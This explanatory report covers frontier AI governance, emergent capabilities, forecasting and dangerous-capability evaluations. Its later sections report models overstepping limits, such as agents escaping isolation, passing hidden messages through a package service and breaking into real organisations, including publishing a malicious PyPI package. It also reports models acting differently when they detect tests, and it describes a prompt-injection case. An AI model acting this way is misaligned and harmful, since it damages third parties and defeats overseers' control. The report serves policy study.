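# Governing highly capable foundation models: unexpected capabilities, safe deployment and proliferation

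## Three problems that highly capable general-purpose models pose for regulators

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A single model can translate, write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry without being built specifically for any of these tasks. This breadth makes foundation models valuable but hard to regulate, because neither the developer nor a government can list in advance everything a new model will be able to do or everyone who will use it. In 2023, a group of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes divided the difficulty into three problems (unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation) and proposed rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

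### Training, weights and access

A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, usually with the simple objective of predicting the next word or part of a word. When the network makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Programmers don't write the model's abilities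 in by hand at either stage, so there is no list of what the finished model can do.

Running a finished model, called inference, costs far less than building one. The weights stay fixed while the network computes an answer to each request. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who obtains a copy of the weights pays only for the hardware to run them. They can also fine-tune the copy to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost.

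A developer's control over a model depends largely on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on machines it controls. Outsiders may get access through a chat application or an interface that lets their own software send requests, and sometimes they can fine-tune the model through the developer's service. All these requests go through the developer's systems, so it can monitor or refuse them, close an account or replace the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta with Llama 4 or DeepSeek with R1, publishes the weights for download. Researchers and small firms can then study the model, adapt it to a neglected language and run it without sending private data to anyone. Anyone who downloads it can also remove its safeguards, and the developer no longer sees how it is used. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but the copies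 people have already downloaded remain.

### What counts as frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses the most capable models of this kind. Its 24 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, academics from universities such as Toronto and Harvard, and researchers at policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and Brookings. Not all of them endorsed every claim. Three of them, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, wrote in a short summary under the same title that readers might suspect a bias towards company interests, since company employees were helping to design rules for their own employers. They called that suspicion healthy.

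The white paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Such abilities could include helping a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. An ability counts as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely.

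The definition excludes narrow systems, even lethal ones. For example, one research team set a drug-discovery system to look for maximally toxic molecules, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. According to the paper, developers of such tools intend the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted laws can deal with them. The developer of a general model, however, may not know that the model has a dangerous ability.

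The word "could" extends the definition to models whose dangers are unproven. The paper did not claim that any model then in use had abilities of this severity. But several of the precautions it recommended, such as assessing risks before a training run begins, only make sense before anyone knows what the model can do. A rule that required proof of danger would take effect too late, so the paper advised regulators to assume that the next generation might meet the definition. Two years later, several companies were in roughly this position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A definition limited to proven dangers would have excluded these models.

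### The three problems

The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them, both during development and after release. As developers add data and computing power, a model's overall error on its training objective falls smoothly, but particular skills have improved less steadily. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, all of which seemed to improve quite suddenly in larger models, though researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or come from the way they measure them. People also discover new abilities after release. For instance, users found that they could make a language model much better at solving problems, without changing its weights, by asking it to reason step by step. Fine-tuning the model or connecting it to tools such as a search engine can bring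 out further abilities.

Testing can prove that a model has an ability, but it cannot rule out abilities that evaluators have not found. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. If a hundred tests for an ability find nothing, they prove only that the model did not show it in those hundred situations.

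Even a developer that knows what its model can do must still keep it from causing harm when the public uses it, which is the deployment safety problem. Developers cannot yet specify precisely what they want a model to do and be sure that it will comply, and malicious users keep looking for ways around safeguards. One of the white paper's examples is an assistant that reads its user's email. An attacker sends a message that looks harmless to a person, but the model treats it as an instruction to send the user's private data elsewhere. This harm occurs without anyone making an obviously harmful request, and neither the user nor the developer intended it. Whether an output is harmful can also depend on context. The same persuasive paragraph may be ordinary in a company's message to its staff but harmful when spread as propaganda, and the developer often cannot tell how it is being used. Nearly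 any measure that blocks harmful uses will also hinder some legitimate ones.

Proliferation is a problem because training a frontier model costs much more than using one, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to create it. They may get access because the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or a competitor reproduces the model. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms. "Frontier AI Regulation" lists this as one of five cases of proliferation, with delays ranging from none to about two years. Theft can also happen before release, so a company may lose control of a model it had decided to keep private.

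### How the problems compound

A company might train a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. Its testers, who are looking for other things, might miss this ability. Their safeguards would cover only the hazards they know about, so nothing would block requests to find these flaws. If the model is closed, the company may notice suspicious use months later, add a filter and close the accounts. If the company has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

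Anderljung and colleagues drew two conclusions from this interaction. First, safeguards should offer some protection against abilities that nobody has yet identified, which is difficult because a filter normally needs a description of what to catch. Second, a developer may learn how important it was to contain a model only after others have it. A closed deployment leaves a developer more room to correct a mistake in testing than an open release, which leaves very little.

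Schuett, one of the authors, later added two problems to the list in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Frontier risks are inherently hard to assess, because many have no precedent and the methods are new, and developers mostly did not follow established practice in corporate risk governance. On the public evidence, none seemed to have an internal audit team that could tell the board, independently of management, how far to trust the company's own risk estimates. Both weaknesses worsen the original three problems, because a company that misjudges a risk and has nobody placed to challenge the judgement is more likely to release a model it cannot take back.

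### Regulating development as well as use

Many AI rules and proposals of the time focused on the setting in which people used a system, such as law enforcement or safety-critical infrastructure, and left each sector to its own regulator. The white paper described this approach as valuable but insufficient. A regulator can inspect a hospital or an electricity company, but not a criminal gang or a hostile government, either of which may obtain a general model with an undetected ability. Sectoral rules also apply rather late, because thieves can take the weights before launch, and companies often use a model internally or try it out on paid testers well before the public sees it. The white paper therefore proposed regulating a frontier model throughout its life, including its development, its general release and later improvements to it.

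The opposing view is that governments should regulate AI by its use, as they have usually done with technology. Perault (2025) argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. No single law governs how manufacturers build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. The comparison works well for fraud or discrimination, where a court can find the culprit and compensate the victim, but less well for a manufactured epidemic. The white paper was meant to cover only harms so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough, and much of the disagreement is about whether frontier models make such harms feasible. Someone who thinks they do not has good reason to prefer regulating use.

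A third position is to regulate large AI developers as companies, perhaps once their annual spending on research or computing passes a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They point out that rules on use can burden developers too, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI, and that rules triggered by a model's technical properties go out of date quickly. Their approach overlaps with the 2023 white paper, which also put duties on frontier developers and recommended company-wide measures such as security and internal risk governance.

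The frontier rules were proposed as one part of a wider set of policies, not as a replacement for sectoral rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues for layers of regulation, with dedicated rules for the harms that only frontier models can cause, so that sectoral regulators can concentrate on the areas they know best.

### The proposal

The scheme has three parts. Experts from industry, academia and civil society would write and keep revising safety standards. Regulators would learn about frontier development through disclosure requirements, audits and whistleblower protection. Self-regulation was not expected to be enough, so governments would secure compliance through measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and, for the riskiest activities, licensing.

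As a first set of standards, they suggested that developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would also examine the model. The developer would then decide how to deploy it based on the assessed risk, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release. After release, the developer would watch for new information and repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months. For frontier models in particular, they also suggested strong security against theft and avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next.

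### Limits the authors admitted

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute. Better wording alone would not solve the problem, because a developer needs to know before training whether the rules will apply, and the unexpected capabilities problem implies that nobody can reliably say in advance whether a planned model will be dangerous. Some of the group would have preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities, which at least avoids having to judge danger in advance.

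The simplest option they considered was a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They mentioned 10^26 floating-point operations, which they estimated would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone. A developer can calculate this figure before training, and anyone who can afford such a run can probably afford to comply. The drawback they noted is that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the later example of o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless adopted the 10^26 figure, according to a comparison by the consultancy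 KPMG.

The proposal also assumes that frontier models will remain expensive to build. If millions of people could make one, according to the proposal, governments might do better to regulate use and defend against the dangers. The assumption has held so far for the leading developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost of developing state-of-the-art models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The assumption holds less well for those who follow, because less wealthy groups can acquire some of the same skills much more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Rules for a handful of rich companies can therefore cover the developers that first produce a capability, but won't necessarily cover everyone who later acquires it.

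The authors acknowledged that regulation carries its own risks. It could slow useful innovation, concentrate power in the companies that obtain licences, give governments power they might abuse, or come to serve the interests of the industry whose expertise regulators need. They were also unsure how dangerous future models would be, and how soon. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They argued that work on standards and on visibility for regulators could begin at once because it would also help with the harms of existing systems.

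## Why new capabilities surprise their developers

A model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add computing power, but it is a poor guide to when any particular skill will appear. This error, called the training loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a broad body of text. It follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in training compute cuts it by about the same proportion.

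### Smooth loss, uneven skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how a model's loss (its average prediction error) can be predictable while its individual skills are not. One example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to one day's weather. Addition is such a small part of what a model can write that it can improve enormously while the average barely changes.

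Users sometimes discover a model's abilities after its release. In an early case, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), written by a group based mainly at Google, gives the usual definition of these sudden skills. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. As training compute increases, the score stays near chance and then climbs steeply. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scores close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improves sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model, does so only at about 10^23. The threshold therefore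 depends on the model as well as the skill, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data, for instance, could lower it.

People can easily misread the flat part of such a curve. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later scored clearly above chance, so more scale was enough.

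### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score jumps suddenly.

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. For a task with 32 parts, the probability is p^32.

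| Accuracy per token | All 10 right | All 32 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 72% |

The largest per-token gain in the table, from 0.5 to 0.8, adds only 11 points to the ten-token score, while the much smaller gain from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. At 0.5, a test of 100 questions would most likely record no correct answers, so a researcher would plot a flat line at zero for a series of models even though they were improving.

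Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the argument, stating that token-level probability follows a smooth power law underneath the jumps in accuracy. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, and on six of their emergent tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they didn't think this explained everything, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where a model picks one answer and there is no long chain of token probabilities to multiply.

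In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues examined multiple-choice questions of this kind. They tested copies of models saved at different points in training and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous metrics: the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the true answer. All three metrics improved markedly once the loss dropped below a certain level. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This definition is useful to developers because loss is what they can predict, but finding the threshold normally requires a model that has already crossed it.

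Chance may also play a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ in their random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as a network's starting weights. On an addition task, the results fall into two clusters, even when measured with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token. An average over many seeds could still look like steady progress. A company that can afford only one very large training run sees only one result, which may fall in either cluster.

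Experiments on small networks can show that real jumps happen, but not how common they are in frontier models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), think that both sides have relied too much on benchmark curves. They would call an ability emergent if researchers could find a compact internal mechanism that explains it, whether or not the curve is abrupt. Researchers have yet to apply that standard to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

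### What the objection leaves standing

An all-or-nothing metric is often the right one for judging danger. An attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about the metric's mathematical form. Even if every reported jump came from multiplying together probabilities that rise smoothly, the jump in what people could do with the model would still be real.

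If the objection is right and the underlying probability rises smoothly, new capabilities may be easier to predict. A developer could measure the probability in small models and extrapolate to estimate when larger ones will be able to complete the whole task. PassUntil, one of the forecasting methods that Berti and colleagues survey, takes a similar approach. It samples answers from a model until one is correct, which lets it measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

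In practice the calculation is harder than the table suggests. Steps differ in difficulty, and if a model always fails one of them, its success rate on the whole task is zero, even if it gets the other nine right 99% of the time. Many tasks also have no single correct sequence of tokens to score against. Wei and colleagues had the smooth loss curves but could not use them to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

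In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that large, discontinuous jumps in general capability are unlikely as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They did not claim that progress would be gradual in calendar time, because the inputs may themselves speed up. A single skill could also still appear abruptly, since their argument is about general capability. If they are right, a developer that scales up in modest steps should usually get some warning, though it might be too general to show which skill to test for. The prospect of a warning supports the 2023 white paper's advice against large leaps between generations.

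### How accurate forecasts have been

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions against newer ones, using 38 models in all. The method they then used for real forecasts has two steps. A straight line relates the release date of the leading models to their Elo ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two models' answers. An S-shaped curve then relates Elo to the benchmark score:

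Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Here c, d, e and f are constants fitted to past data, and σ is an S-shaped function that stays near 0, rises steeply, then levels off near 1. Because the curve includes a steep rise, a skill can appear abruptly and still be predictable. But the method needs data from some models whose performance has already started to rise, because until then the data don't show where the steep part begins.

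In the backtests, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on leading models. A variant that replaced Elo with a summary of other benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2 points. The best method based on training compute did worse, at 10.5 points, perhaps because release dates reflect better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. These figures are rather noisy because they are based on few leading models.

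For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a simple setup and 87% with the best available one. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, the predictions were 55% and 66%. They warned that their predictions might be too low because they had left out recent gains from using more compute at inference. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came close to the maximum score on Cybench. Three months of further progress explains some of the gap of more than 30 points, but probably not most of it.

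### Gains after training

A forecast also has to account for the setups people will build around a model once it exists. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple setup, while the best public setup known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

Prompting is the easiest way to improve a model's performance. Wei and colleagues report that asking for intermediate reasoning steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. A developer that tried the technique on small models first would have seen no benefit and might have dropped it. The benefits of fine-tuning can also depend on model size. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved them only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the improvement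 in smaller models of a different type.

Tools help partly because they let a model check its work. A model that can run the program it has written can use any error message to try again. In the ten-part task from the table, a model with 0.8 accuracy per part had an 11% chance of complete success. If it can detect when a part has failed and attempt each part up to three times, each part succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2^3, or 0.992. The chance of completing all ten then rises to 92% without any change to the model's weights.

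*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. With a gain of 5 on a task, a model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP would perform that task as well as a model without the technique trained on 10^26, the threshold that several American states have adopted. The gains differ from task to task, so one figure cannot describe how much a technique improves a model overall.

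More recent measurements concern how much computing a model uses while it works on a problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the team allowed 5 million tokens for each attempt, while published results typically allow about 64,000. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could also submit more than one answer, in some runs with no feedback and in others after learning whether the last answer was right.

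Scores kept rising well past the usual budget cut-off in mathematics, cybersecurity and several other fields, though less on some benchmarks than on others. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations, by a growing amount. The techniques were deliberately simple, so tailoring them to a task would probably raise scores further. Telling a model whether its answer is right is realistic for hacking, where attackers often get this feedback because an attack usually either works or fails.

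### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners, largely because of its skill at cyberattack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In one test, models tried to turn security flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system). Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

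The change looks less sudden in another of their tests, which gives partial credit. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, roughly double, along with a handful at levels 3 and 4 and ten at level 5, which means complete control of the program. This is largely what one would expect from the metric argument, but an attacker cares mainly about level 5, where the count rose from none to ten.

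Saying that a capability was "not explicitly trained" also doesn't mean it was unexpected. Anthropic wanted a better programmer, and much of the knowledge needed to repair a software flaw is also needed to exploit it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely. Anthropic seems to have expected a general advance without aiming at this particular result.

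AISI's tests offer a check from outside the company. AISI uses two kinds of cyber exercise. The first consists of self-contained tasks, like those in capture-the-flag contests, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 of these tasks. AISI sorts them into four levels: "technical non-expert", "apprentice", "practitioner" and "expert". The second kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. In one range, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a corporate network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, centres on industrial control systems.

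No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also completed more than 85% of the easier, apprentice-level tasks, but several other frontier models scored about the same, according to UC Today's trade-press article *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*. Mythos Preview's lead was larger on The Last Ones, which requires a model to sustain a long attack. It was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished.

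The new model completed about 40% more steps than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but its rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 3 in 10. The step count gave some warning, because Opus 4.6 already got halfway through, but there was no way to tell from it how soon a model would finish.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. But if the 32 steps in The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, raising accuracy per step from about 96% to 98%, a change a developer could easily overlook, would double the completion rate.

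These networks were easy targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Existing trends predicted the direction of these results but not their timing. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The first rate implies tasks about 2.8 times as long after a year, and the second nearly 6 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. One odd result in the earlier data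 does not seem to explain the miss, since leaving out any single model would have moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, such a model would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI found that the advance was clear in exploiting software flaws but much less clear in finding them. The number of serious flaws that major organisations reported in their software rose sharply in spring 2026, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to use its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers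 had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Progress on Anthropic's own index of general capability also speeds up at this model, to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the company splits the trend. The error bars are large because few of the benchmarks in the index are hard enough to measure a model this capable. Anthropic attributes the gain to advances by human researchers but keeps the details confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the research and compute behind the model also grew unusually fast. They would need to know this before treating the model as a counterexample to the DeepMind argument.

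It was also unclear whether the faster pace would last. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks, but two months is too short to establish a new trend. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models that beat its forecast were an isolated break or the start of faster progress. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight token limit, so a more capable model could not have scored higher on them.

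## Testing for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results

Because forecasts miss so much, a developer has to test each model for dangerous abilities and decide beforehand how to act on the results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to organise this. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper deals with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

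Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to run two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit security flaws. An alignment evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down. They expected good alignment evaluations to be harder to build, because a model has to behave well in every setting, including those nobody has tried. They therefore suggested, as a precaution, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims nobody gave it.

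Under their scheme, before training a model, the developer tests earlier and smaller ones and forecasts how the planned model will score. It then repeats the tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. If a result is worrying, the developer can pause training, change the training method, train a weaker model or restrict access. They also advised companies not to promise investors or customers a release date, because doing so makes it harder to stop.

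### From a threat scenario to a decision

Cyberattack is the easiest capability to follow through this process because developers disclosed so much about it in 2026. The evaluator starts with a threat scenario, such as a criminal group that wants to break into a well-defended network but has nobody who can find an unknown flaw in the network's software. The group can't break in today without that expertise, so the evaluator builds tasks that require it.

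Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began with Cybench in February 2025. It later added harder benchmarks that test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. It also uses scenarios from outside firms, which offer more variety than it could build alone.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A model that refuses to hack will score badly however skilled it is, so developers usually run these tests without the classifiers that protect the public product. Sometimes they use a "helpful-only" version that has not had the usual safety training. Evaluators also give the model tools and plenty of time. The cyber runs that Anthropic investigated in 2026 each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

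The test produces a success rate, which somebody then has to compare with a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes its two thresholds, High and Critical, in words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No benchmark score corresponds exactly to "many" or "well-protected", so people have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

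OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model rated High before deploying it. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model rated Critical, but OpenAI had acted earlier. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and the company began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. It also required its strictest security for all work on Astra. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused because staff had not yet moved them to environments that met the new standard.

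### Why a clean result proves little

One success proves that a model can do a task, while failures only limit how often it can. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a record of nothing but failures:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

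A model that fails a task in all 100 test attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3%, though a tester might report the result as clean. At that rate, an attacker who can run the model 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has the same prompts, tools and budget as the tester. In Pimpale and colleagues' software results, the best public setup nearly doubled one Claude model's score. If a developer's threshold had been between the two scores, the choice of setup would have determined whether the model crossed it. McFadyen and colleagues found that the token budget matters in the same way. A developer can leave a margin by acting while scores are still below the threshold, but it cannot know how wide the margin should be, because that depends on techniques nobody has invented yet.

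A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model with enough knowledge of its own situation might deliberately behave well during an evaluation. This had become a practical problem by 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test could hold back if the test measures capability, making its score too low, or behave better than it would elsewhere if the test measures alignment.

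Models can also behave worse when they recognize that they are being tested. In September 2026 Anthropic reported placing two of its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated copy of a real incident. Both took harmful actions at rates the company found concerning, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The experiment cannot show whether the models are reckless in general or only when nothing is at stake, and Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

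### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can itself do harm. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants a dangerous model can train it on published test tasks, and that attackers can also use the techniques testers develop to draw out a model's capabilities. They also worried about what a model might do during a test. In their fairly mild example, testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages, which they sent to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues warned that, in the extreme case, a model might spread itself during a badly managed test of whether it can.

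In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal cyber test, its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes how it happened in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Several agents (copies of a model working through a task with tools) were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. They reached the internet through the same service.

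Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In each case the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

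In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the company as real in its written reasoning but carried on, in some runs assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that came to worry Anthropic most. Inside the fictional environment, it found instructions telling employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It responded by trying to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money to buy a number and failed, then found a free email provider that PyPI had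 not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into the company's infrastructure.

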